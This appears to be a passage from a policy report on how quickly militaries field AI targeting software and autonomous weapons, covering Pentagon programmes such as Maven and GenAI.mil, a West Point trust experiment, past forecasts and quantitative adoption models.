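The dispute has probably had little effect on autonomous weapons so far. A large language model is too slow and needs too much computing power to run on a small drone, and the weapons that search for vehicles in Ukraine use much simpler software. The dispute is more likely to affect targeting software such as Maven, because contractors have to check that whatever replaces Claude works equally well.

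One company's refusal seems to delay the Pentagon only until it switches suppliers, which takes little time when several rivals make similar products. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. A refusal by many skilled employees would be harder to get around. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both lost staff after signing Pentagon contracts without the limits that Anthropic had wanted.

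### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the most ambitious of the reforms, an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the US military's 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in operations. Its leader would hold four-star rank, the highest in normal use. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), its purpose is to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

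The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is planning it, and its leaders sent out a schedule on 30 November. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to give the services directions on careers in robotics by 4 December and consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

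A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January. The planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate some of his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law in time. That would let work begin, but a later defence secretary could undo the delegation much more easily than a law.

The plan resembles the US Navy's aeronautics bureau of the 1920s, which controlled both aircraft and pilot training. It also addresses Rosen's point about promotion, since officers who specialise in robotics would have a four-star post to aim for. The Army's drone operators are now enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots, and graduates of its AI scholar programme have fared worse in promotions than the Army as a whole. If the new careers attract good officers, the effects will still take years to reach the senior ranks, whatever the command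 has achieved by October 2027.

The four services still control most of the people, bases and money. Replicator had to work through the services despite strong support from the deputy defence secretary. Whether the new command gets its own budget will probably matter more than its rank.

### What a war would change

Steckler expects a total war against an equal, such as China, to remove political obstacles first. Congress would pass budgets quickly, and public opposition to military AI would mostly disappear. Bureaucracy would speed up soon afterwards. Commanders would stick with familiar weapons until they saw the consequences. Testing would get much shorter, as it did in Ukraine, though no commander would accept a weapon that was too dangerous to his own side.

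He thinks three obstacles would largely remain. More money would help engineers but might not solve some technical problems. The United States would still need batteries, rare-earth minerals and simple chips from China, the country it would be fighting. Units would still have to learn to use the new systems together. He also expects people to keep authorizing the use of force, although he allows that a much larger and faster war could change this.

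Most of his evidence about which obstacles give way in war comes from Ukraine, so Ukraine can't also serve as an independent test. It does offer a useful comparison between F-16 fighters and small drones. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16s, and top Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error during that time. The same military could put a new small drone into service within weeks. Even in a war for survival, integrating a complicated weapon takes much longer than integrating a simple one.

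Limited wars have removed fewer obstacles. American troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds died because of delays of several years. The Army and Marines also took several years to begin serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Soldiers were dying in both cases, but the United States itself was not in danger.

LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, is the best recent example of the United States fielding a weapon quickly. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later, during the war with Iran, faster than any other American weapon in this history, including the Predator.

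But the contract came months before that war began, so the war cannot explain why the Pentagon bought LUCAS so quickly. The money came from a programme set up by 2022 to speed up purchases. SpektreWorks had also copied a proven design, the Iranian Shahed, which normally flies to coordinates set before launch. The firm therefore avoided the hard technical problems, and commanders could approve each target in the ordinary way. LUCAS is good evidence that a small firm can get a simple drone into combat within a year, even if it starts in peacetime, but much weaker evidence about drones that choose their own targets. It also isn't clear how many SpektreWorks can build.

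Rushing equipment into service has often gone badly, leaving troops to discover the faults. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, Marines had to rely on the hastily fielded M-16 rifle, which often failed. In the early 2000s, the Army issued body armour without properly testing it.

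A rushed weapon can still be worth having. The United States rushed the B-29 and found it useful enough to build its bombing of Japan around it. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about bad drones: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude works when a failure means a cheap drone crashes in a field. But an autonomous weapon can also fail by attacking the wrong people, including its own side, and a unit that has seen this happen may refuse to use even an improved version.

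Steckler therefore expects a war to produce very large numbers of cheap human-piloted drones and far fewer fully autonomous ones. That seems right for the first year or two, but he may be too confident that militaries would still require human approval in a longer war. Heavy jamming would prevent commanders from approving strikes, so they would have to either let drones choose targets within an area the commanders had set or go without them. An army losing ground would be under strong pressure to let the drones choose, even if the software still made many mistakes.

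## Does software escape the obstacles that slowed earlier weapons?

Several of the eight obstacles in Steckler's list come from things that take a long time to build or buy, so software might avoid a good part of them. In 1972 the US Air Force had six pods that could guide laser bombs to targets around Hanoi, and any more had to be manufactured. A headquarters with a good targeting program can send copies to every other headquarters in a day, provided they have computers that can run it.

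Software seems to shorten the early part of adoption, up to the point where a unit has the program and can open it. There is much less evidence that it shortens the later part, in which units learn to fight differently.

### Free copies and civilian research

The first copy of a program may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but each further copy costs almost nothing. By contrast, an air force that wanted twice as many guided bombs had to pay roughly twice as much. Updates can also improve weapons already in service. If an enemy starts using a new decoy, engineers can retrain the recognition software and load it onto thousands of drones in storage.

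Civilian firms pay for most of the research and give some of it away. O'Neill's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes cat owners who built flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey. One used YOLO, an object-recognition program, and another learned to code to build theirs. The same kind of program can be trained to recognise tanks. AI now writes much of the code at leading technology companies, so a small team can build and revise a program much faster than before.

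Military software can move quickly too. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) describe a programme to help American operational headquarters process and act on large amounts of data. Its first usable version took 18 months, compared with an average of more than 12 years for major weapons. Six months later, it had spread around the world. Plumb used to run the office responsible, so she is partly praising her own work.

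### Two million users of GenAI.mil

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office into its research branch. Plumb and Horowitz warned that the move would slow adoption, because the Pentagon already had many promising AI pilot projects that never grew. The warning now looks wrong, at least for general office tools, because four months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots.

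The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT at the end of August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). About 3 million military and civilian workers can use the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In one week in September, nine months after launch, more than 2 million of them did, or about two thirds (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Some may have opened it only once, so the number of "power users", about half a million, is a better indication of how many people rely on it (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million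 'power users'*).

No weapon in this history reached as large a share of a military as fast as GenAI.mil did. But the approval for ChatGPT covers only unclassified work, which rules out most targeting, and one use officials have boasted about is writing reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A chatbot also requires very little organisational change, since people can use it at their desks while their unit works as it always has. GenAI.mil is therefore strong evidence that a huge military can give nearly everyone a program within a year, but weak evidence about how soon brigades will fight differently.

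### AI-written code under the September rules

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets the Pentagon's rules for software, including code written by AI. (DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The rules took effect on 8 September, and much of the text is about speed. They make a fast purchasing route the preferred one for all software. Teams should test each change to the code as they make it, instead of waiting for a final trial. Testers must accept results from automated tests, and data from real use, if these are realistic enough. Officials approving a program should also accept evidence another office has already gathered.

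The same rules limit how much time AI can save. Under them, AI-generated code is "unverified input" that must go through much the same review and testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function, which would surely include the software that picks a weapon's target. According to guidance on the Pentagon's Code.mil site, generative AI turns developers from creators into reviewers.

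Suppose an update takes six weeks to write, two to review and four to test. If AI cuts the writing to one week, the update takes seven weeks instead of twelve, a much smaller gain than the sixfold increase in writing speed. To deliver updates much faster than that, the Pentagon would have to speed up review and testing as well, and AI can help with both.

The rules mostly exempt research and prototypes until the software moves into purchase or operational use. AI may therefore speed up demonstrations more than fielding, which would make the gap between them look longer. The Pentagon's own programmers also started late with AI coding tools. In February the Pentagon was still looking for tools for them, and it acknowledged in its request to companies that such tools were already commonplace in the commercial sector, MeriTalk reported.

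### Data, judgement and an enemy who adapts

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the best-known argument against expecting software to transform war quickly. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to a nearby family is acceptable in order to destroy the tank. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so militaries can use more of it, which increases their need for good data and judgement. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay add that both may be scarce in war.

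Their 2020 paper sorts military tasks by these two needs.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can define the goal in advance** | Machines do well. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting errors |
| **The goal needs difficult judgement** | People and machines work together. Example: intelligence and planning | People do better. Example: strategy and command |

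The pattern of fielding by the end of 2026 fits this table quite well. GenAI.mil belongs with administration and Maven with intelligence and planning. Terminal guidance belongs in the top left because a person has already chosen the target and the camera continuously supplies data about it. The Harpy belongs there too, because a radar's transmissions identify it. Weapons that search for vehicles or people belong in the top right, and there is the least evidence that these are used regularly.

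How often targeting software picks the right target depends partly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 enemy vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for enemy vehicles. It would identify 9 enemy vehicles and 20 civilian ones as targets. Near a front line that civilians have left, the same software might be right nearly every time. An army could therefore reasonably refuse to use a drone that it had fielded in an earlier war.

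Enemies also react to the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem or corrupt the data from which the software learns. Frequent updates partly solve this, but each one needs fresh examples of what the enemy is doing. Armies can collect these every day in wartime but have to guess in peacetime. The shortage of examples is less serious in a conflict with few kinds of target. O'Neill points out that Islamic State in Mosul would have needed software to recognise only two types of tank, because no others were in the city.

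Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before large language models became widely useful, and they probably separated prediction from judgement too sharply. Models now rank targets and draft plans, and both tasks are at least partly matters of judgement. Newer models also handle unfamiliar situations much better. But even a very good model can't account for a school that is missing from its data.

### Small processors and 3,000 test flights

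Weight limits still force small drones to run cut-down software. A better processor needs more power and so a heavier battery, and the added weight means the drone needs more power to fly. O'Neill calls this a weight–power spiral. He adds that good optical sensors are expensive and that smoke or camouflage can defeat them. Cheaper and more efficient chips will ease the weight problem over time, but they won't enable cameras to see through solid cover such as a roof.

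Retesting is harder for weapons than for programs in a headquarters. Suppose an army will accept a weapon that attacks the wrong object at most once in a thousand attacks. Even if the weapon makes no mistakes in testing, testers need about 3,000 trials to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard. They can run targeting software on 3,000 stored images in minutes, but 3,000 live drone flights, at one every ten minutes for eight hours a day, would take about two months. If the software changes every month, a new version will arrive before they finish testing the last one.

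Testers can use simulation to reduce the number of flights, and a change to the radio may not require retesting the target recognition. An army might also accept one error in a hundred, which takes about 300 trials to demonstrate. All these figures assume that the trials resemble the war, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand for a weapon that searches for targets.

### Electric motors in old factories

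A new technology can be widely available for decades before most of the gains arrive. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the following decade.

The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories were laid out. A single steam engine had turned a long shaft, and belts connected every machine to it, so the machines had to stand along the shaft. Many owners saved some fuel by replacing the engine with one large electric motor, but they kept the shaft. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could build new factories with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

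Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, applies this history to the US Air Force. Like Ding, he thinks that spreading a general-purpose technology is harder than inventing it. He wants the service to create a career field for AI engineers, place them in ordinary squadrons, and keep one senior AI leader in post for six to ten years. The engineers would begin with dull work such as scheduling and fuel planning. The paper's example is an imaginary engineer, so it doesn't show that the method works. But the Pentagon seems to have reached a similar view. According to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, it set up a task force to help units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, change how they work with GenAI.mil.

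A headquarters that uses Maven only to produce the old target list faster is a bit like a factory that has replaced its engine and changed nothing else. It can still gain a lot. In the 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of 2,000. But the corps achieved this partly by reorganising its targeting cell, so the example supports both the view that software alone can bring large gains and the view that such gains depend on reorganisation.

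Forty years is probably much too long an estimate for targeting software. Factory owners had good reason to wait until their old buildings and steam engines wore out. But a headquarters can change its procedures in months if its commander insists. The closest military equivalent of those factories is the officer corps, whose senior members learned their trade decades ago.

### How cadets responded to a machine's advice

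Units also have to learn how far to trust the software. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in training, and whether the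 advice was correct.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These rates look low partly because the AI was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

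Cadets rejected correct advice from the machine almost as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of rounds compared with 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from trusting a machine too much does not make them more willing to accept good advice. Ignoring a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the researchers describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

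The 44 per cent figure is doubtful, though. It is based on 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so these seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who kept that answer would then be counted as having rejected the AI's advice.

The finding on over-trust is more solid, but military training may not explain it. The cadets knew more about AI, and they did the experiment three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a problem that the machine has failed to flag, which seems to be what went wrong with Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. Still, it suggests that officers can learn to doubt a machine when they should. But the Pentagon cannot give each of Maven's 100,000 users the four years of teaching that West Point can give its cadets.

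### Which obstacles hold, weaken or vanish

These verdicts are for a fairly rich military in peacetime.

| Obstacle | Targeting software | Terminal guidance | Weapons that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Weakens | Vanishes | Holds |
| Procurement | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
| Testing | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
| Training | Holds | Weakens | Holds |
| Industry | Vanishes for most buyers | Weakens | Weakens for small weapons, holds for large ones |
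| Officer careers | Weakens | Vanishes | Holds |

Targeting software speeds up a process that headquarters already follow, so an army can start using it before rewriting its doctrine. Terminal guidance also needs little new doctrine, because it changes only the last few hundred metres of an attack that pilots already make. A weapon that searches for targets raises new doctrinal questions, such as who sets the search area and how to keep friendly troops out of it. The Harpy is an exception, because air forces already had doctrine for attacking radars.

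**Procurement.** The September rules and the quick spread of GenAI.mil suggest that the Pentagon can now buy software much faster than it buys weapons. An army can add guidance modules to drones it already has, but otherwise it has to buy the drones first. A weapon that chooses its own targets must still win its own funding and, in the United States, usually pass two senior reviews.

**Testing.** Developers can test targeting software cheaply by replaying stored images, but this doesn't show whether tired staff will check the software's results. When terminal guidance fails, the weapon usually misses but lands near the target a person chose. A weapon that searches for its own targets can attack something nobody meant to attack, so it needs far more trials.

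**Training.** People can learn to operate targeting software in days, but they need much longer to learn when to distrust it. Terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. Weapons that search for their own targets need fewer pilots, but their commanders have to understand how the software will behave in a particular place, and few people can teach them. Herzog and Kunertova's *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists insufficient training, inflexible command and obsolete doctrine among the things that can stop a military from fielding a new system.

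Software can be copied without a factory, and a state that can't write its own can often buy it, but programmers are in short supply. Herzog and Kunertova note that young programmers in places like Silicon Valley are usually not excited by military work, and that large arms companies struggle to attract them. Even free software needs a drone to carry it. Small drones are fairly easy to make if Chinese parts are available, but large uncrewed ships and aircraft need the same yards and factories as crewed ones.

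Terminal guidance does not threaten officers' careers. Targeting software has not threatened senior posts so far, but it could if headquarters began to shrink. Weapons that replace pilots or tank crews face the problem Rosen described, and developing software faster does not shorten the 25 years it takes an officer to become a general.

The table would look different for Ukraine, where the war has weakened doctrine, procurement and testing as obstacles for all three kinds of system.

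### Who gets which weapons first

O'Neill sorts autonomous weapons into three tiers and expects the simplest to spread fastest. The first tier, which he calls "minimum viable product", consists of homemade weapons that use commercial parts and widely available software. He rates their risk of spreading as very high, especially to armed groups, criminals and weak armies. These weapons are fragile, and a single one does little damage to a modern force.

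The second tier is "military off-the-shelf", meaning finished weapons that can be ordered. Almost anyone with enough money can acquire them, though using them well takes some organisation. The Harpy has gone to Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In 2018 there were reports that the Chinese company Ziyan had sold its Blowfish A2 to the United Arab Emirates. This armed drone can form swarms and search for targets, but it is unclear how much its operators control. People still supervise many of the weapons in this tier.

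O'Neill thinks strong armies have less reason to hurry, because an autonomous weapon has to outperform the weapons they already have. Russian artillery in Ukraine has hit targets within five minutes of a drone finding them. Automating the rest of the process would save little of that time, since the crew would still have to load and aim the gun and the shell would still have to reach the target.

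Parts of this argument have held up better than others. O'Neill and his co-authors finished their survey of the literature in April 2023, before Russia and Ukraine were making small drones by the million. Those countries' large regular armies have since become the main users of weapons built from commercial parts, and jamming gave them a reason to want autonomy even though they had plenty of artillery. The tiers are also about who can get a weapon, and access doesn't always lead to routine use. An armed group with one good programmer and ten drones might have a weapon that chooses its own targets years before a NATO army does, but never come close to using it routinely.

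The third tier, "boutique" weapons, includes uncrewed combat aircraft that fly alongside fighters. They cost billions of dollars to develop, and the few states that can afford them have good reason not to share them. Software helps least here, because the aircraft still need stealthy airframes, networks of sensors and long trials. In early 2024, O'Neill expected acceptable versions to take about another decade unless there was a major war or a similar shock.

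## How can the speed of fielding be forecast in numbers?

O'Neill's estimate that acceptable uncrewed combat aircraft were about a decade away is useful because anyone can check it in 2034. Most predictions about military robots are too vague to check. An exception is the pair of numerical goals that the US Congress wrote into law in 2000, whose deadlines have long passed.

### A third of the bombers by 2010

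In Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the U.S. Congress set the armed forces a goal that a third of their aircraft for striking deep behind enemy lines be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The law defined both categories narrowly. The deep-strike fleet meant two types of stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, plus at least 30 new unmanned ones, so a few dozen unmanned bombers would have met the goal for aircraft. Ground combat vehicles meant only those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a huge programme to equip its future force.

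The forces fielded none. According to a U.S. Department of Defense budget document, the Pentagon did not expect to decide on developing an operational version of its strike drone until about 2012, so the programme would have missed the deadline even if the Pentagon had not cancelled it in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists just two aircraft from a successor programme, both for demonstration only.

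Congress had used the Army's Future Combat Systems programme to define its goal for ground vehicles, but in 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, recommended cancelling the programme's crewed vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*. The Army then planned to put its autonomous navigation system on a new unmanned vehicle, but GAO reports that it cancelled both the system and the vehicle in 2011. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later called the one-third target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army's *RAS Strategy*, its plan for robots, places unmanned combat vehicles in the "far-term".

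Congress was right that drones would spread. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that drones made up 41 per cent of all US military aircraft, up from 5 per cent in 2005. But nearly three quarters of those drones were Ravens, which are small surveillance aircraft, and only about 3 per cent were types that could carry missiles. A forecaster in 2000 could have correctly predicted the technology and the speed of its spread but been wrong about which missions would change.

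The goal was probably never a sincere forecast, either. According to *Warplanes* (Cole, 2000), Senator John Warner, who proposed it, conceded that the services would be starting from scratch but wanted to push them by "laying down a marker". Nobody expected the target to be met literally, according to *Senators Love Robots* (2006). Officials nevertheless kept treating it as a plan. The U.S. Department of Defense described its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* as a step towards both goals, although the strike-drone programme had already ended. In *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, a Pentagon briefing from July 2006, Weatherington (2006) repeated a newer official expectation that about 45 per cent of the future long-range strike force would be unmanned.

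Official fielding targets, including Replicator's, have mostly been too optimistic, perhaps because the people who set them want to speed up deployment. The strike drone programme's own schedule was a better guide, since its budget document showed that no squadron would have the drone by 2010.

### "Years, not decades"

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The letter said deploying such weapons was feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law.

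The signatories were probably right about feasibility. If the attack in Libya in March 2020 was autonomous, it came less than five years after the letter. If the first case was Ukraine's Scout drone in 2023, it came about eight years after. However, their forecast rules out very little, since almost anything before 2035 would fit it. They also claimed only that deployment was feasible, and eleven years later there is still little evidence that any army routinely uses weapons that search for people.

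Forecasters of AI in general have the same trouble separating what machines can do from what organisations will do with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap now looks much too long, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on which of the two events the forecaster has in mind.

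### Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus

The closest thing to a public forecast of fielding is on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. In May 2025, Metaculus (2025) opened a question on when any member of the G20, a group of large economies, will field fully autonomous lethal AI weapons, with no human in the loop. By November 2025, 17 people had answered. Their median forecast was May 2031, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and a quarter after July 2037, including 7.4 per cent after January 2050.

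These figures are a year old and predate the war with Iran, so the current median may be quite different. The group of forecasters is also small. In October 2025, the upper quartile on Metaculus had been June 2036, so it moved by 13 months in a few weeks, though the number of forecasters stayed the same.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "no human in the loop" usually means that nobody has to approve each attack, and on that reading the United States met the condition in 1980 with the Phalanx. A land version of the gun has defended bases in Iraq and Afghanistan against rockets and mortar shells. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016) reports that it detects and intercepts them without an operator's direct intervention, and that the wider system had made more than 300 successful intercepts by early 2016. The Harpy is a stronger example because the radars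 it destroys have crews, whereas someone could exclude the Phalanx on the grounds that shooting down a shell isn't lethal or that the gun doesn't use AI. Four of the Harpy's buyers, including China and Turkey, are in the G20.

The question does not cover Israel or Ukraine, two of the countries most likely to field such weapons early, so either could do so without affecting the answer.

An older question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), was much more precise. It adopted the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, required the drone to have attacked a person autonomously, and accepted only a statement by someone authorized to make it. But the answer depended on official admissions as well as military use. An administrator later voided the question, so it added nothing to the record.

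A usable question might be whether, by the end of 2031, a named military will have given an ordinary combat unit a weapon that searches an area for vehicles and attacks them without a person approving each target. The question should exclude both defensive guns and radar-homing weapons. It should also specify which sources can settle the answer, such as an official document or a report by government auditors.

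### Starting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases. The forecaster works out how often the event happened in those cases, or how long it took, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. This makes the forecaster less likely to judge by the new weapon's attractions alone.

The method's result depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster considers similar. Aircraft carriers took about 20 years from first ship to decisive use, laser-guided bombs took 23 years from first combat trial to general acceptance, and small drones in Ukraine took about three years to reach mass use. A forecaster who compares autonomous weapons to small drones will predict a period about one-seventh as long as one who compares them to carriers.

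Those cases are also flawed because all of them succeeded. Holland Michel and Gettinger's study avoids this problem by starting from a list written before the outcomes were known. In 2009, Peter Singer's book *Wired for War* described dozens of military robots that seemed likely to transform warfare. Seven years later, the two researchers and their students at Bard College looked up 30 of them. Thirteen were active, three were still in development, and fourteen had been cancelled or had fallen out of use. The US Marines abandoned BigDog, a four-legged robot for carrying loads, because it was too noisy.

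The 17 systems still in development in 2009 are the most relevant to a forecast. Four (24 per cent) had been deployed by 2016, a rate of about 0.04 a year for each programme. The rate for a serious weapons programme may be higher, because few of the 17 were targeting systems and some were laboratory projects that nobody intended to field soon. A cancelled programme can also produce technology that later programmes use. The X-47A, a prototype combat drone, led to a navy demonstrator and then to plans for a refuelling drone.

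### The Bass curve

A reference class can give a date for one event, but it doesn't show how quickly a system spreads after that. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a formula for this in 1969, originally for consumer goods such as refrigerators. The share of potential users who have adopted the product after *t* years is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here *p* measures how readily users adopt on their own initiative, and *q* measures how strongly they copy others. Those who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate of *p* + *qF*, where *F* is the share of potential users who already have. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, driven mainly by *p* at the start and increasingly by *q* as the product spreads.

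Suppose that p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 for an army's battalions. These values are assumptions, but two past cases provide a rough check. In the steep part of the curve, p + q is roughly the yearly growth rate of the odds of adoption (the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't). The guided share of American munitions rose from about 7 per cent in 1991 to about 64 per cent in 2003, which implies a p + q of roughly 0.26. The unmanned share of US military aircraft rose from 5 to 41 per cent in about five years, which implies roughly 0.5. The assumed total of 0.41 lies between the two.

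| Assumptions | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Half the army has it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.4 | 14% | 59% | 92% | 9.1 years |
| p halved to 0.005 | 8% | 41% | 84% | 10.9 years |
| q halved to 0.2 | 8% | 25% | 52% | 14.7 years |

In this example, copying affects the speed of fielding more than initiative does. Halving *p* delays the halfway point by less than two years, while halving *q* delays it by more than five. An army that wants to field the system faster should therefore probably put less effort into new trial units and more into helping ordinary battalions learn from those that already have it.

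*q* is nearly impossible to estimate early on. After three years, an army of a hundred battalions would have equipped about six under the first set of assumptions and four with *q* halved, a difference too small to show which path the army was on.

The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. That is reasonable for battalions under one command, but much less so for countries. Most navies never built a carrier fleet, so a Bass curve that counted them all as eventual adopters would have overestimated adoption for a century.

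### A hazard rate for peace and war

A hazard rate suits a single event, such as a military officially bringing into service its first weapon that searches for vehicles and attacks them by itself. If the rate is constant at *h* a year, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−ht).

The rate should be higher in war. Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, summarise research by M. Zachary Taylor, who considers external threats the main reason that countries innovate, and cite Posen in support. The American drone programmes of the 2000s suggest how war speeds up fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, commanders used urgent-needs funding to send new drones straight to Iraq and Afghanistan without lengthy purchasing procedures or competitive tests.

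This research supports a higher rate in war but doesn't say how much higher. The following inputs, for a large and rich military over the five years from 2027 to 2031, are assumptions:

- The rate in peace is 0.08 a year. This is about what two independent programmes would produce if each did as well as the systems in Singer's book. It implies a median wait of nearly nine years.
- The rate in a major war is 0.35 a year, with a median wait of two years.
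- There is a 20 per cent chance that the country will be in such a war throughout the period, and otherwise it will be at peace.

In peace, the chance of fielding within five years is 1 − e^(−0.08 × 5), or 33 per cent. In war, it is 1 − e^(−0.35 × 5), or 83 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of peace and a 20 per cent chance of war, the overall chance is 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 83, or about 43 per cent.

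The next table shows how that 43 per cent changes when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Input | Half | As assumed | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in peace (0.08) | 31% | 43% | 61% |
| Chance of war (20%) | 38% | 43% | 53% |
| Rate in war (0.35) | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The forecast depends most on the peacetime rate, because the country will probably be at peace. Changing the wartime rate affects it least, since a major war already makes the event likely within five years. Knowing how many peacetime programmes are under way and how often such programmes survive would therefore help this forecast more than knowing how fast armies adapt in war, which is the subject of much of the public debate. For a country already fighting for its survival, the forecast depends only on the wartime rate.

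Assuming that a war lasts exactly five years is unrealistic. For a mixture of peace and war, the forecaster adds up the yearly rates and puts the total into the same formula. If war broke out after two years and lasted the other three, the total would be 0.08 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.21, and the chance would be 70 per cent. If there were war only in the last year, the chance would be 49 per cent.

The peacetime rate may also rise as AI improves and working weapons become easier to build. If it started at 0.08 and grew by 20 per cent a year, the chance of fielding within five years in peacetime would be 48 per cent instead of 33 per cent. However, much of what slows fielding is testing, training and doctrine, which better software speeds up less.

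As an outside comparison, the Metaculus forecast implies a rate of about 0.08 a year until April 2029, about 0.2 for the next two years, and about 0.1 after that. These rates are similar to the assumptions above, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters were answering a different question. There is also no obvious reason for the rate to rise in 2029 and fall in 2031, so the changes may just reflect how a few people drew their curves.

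A forecast of this kind should be updated as time passes without the event. If an analyst initially thinks the peacetime rate is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.16 a year, then after five years without the event she should put the chance of the lower rate at about 65 per cent, because a wait that long is more likely at the lower rate.

### Approval, purchase, training and doctrine

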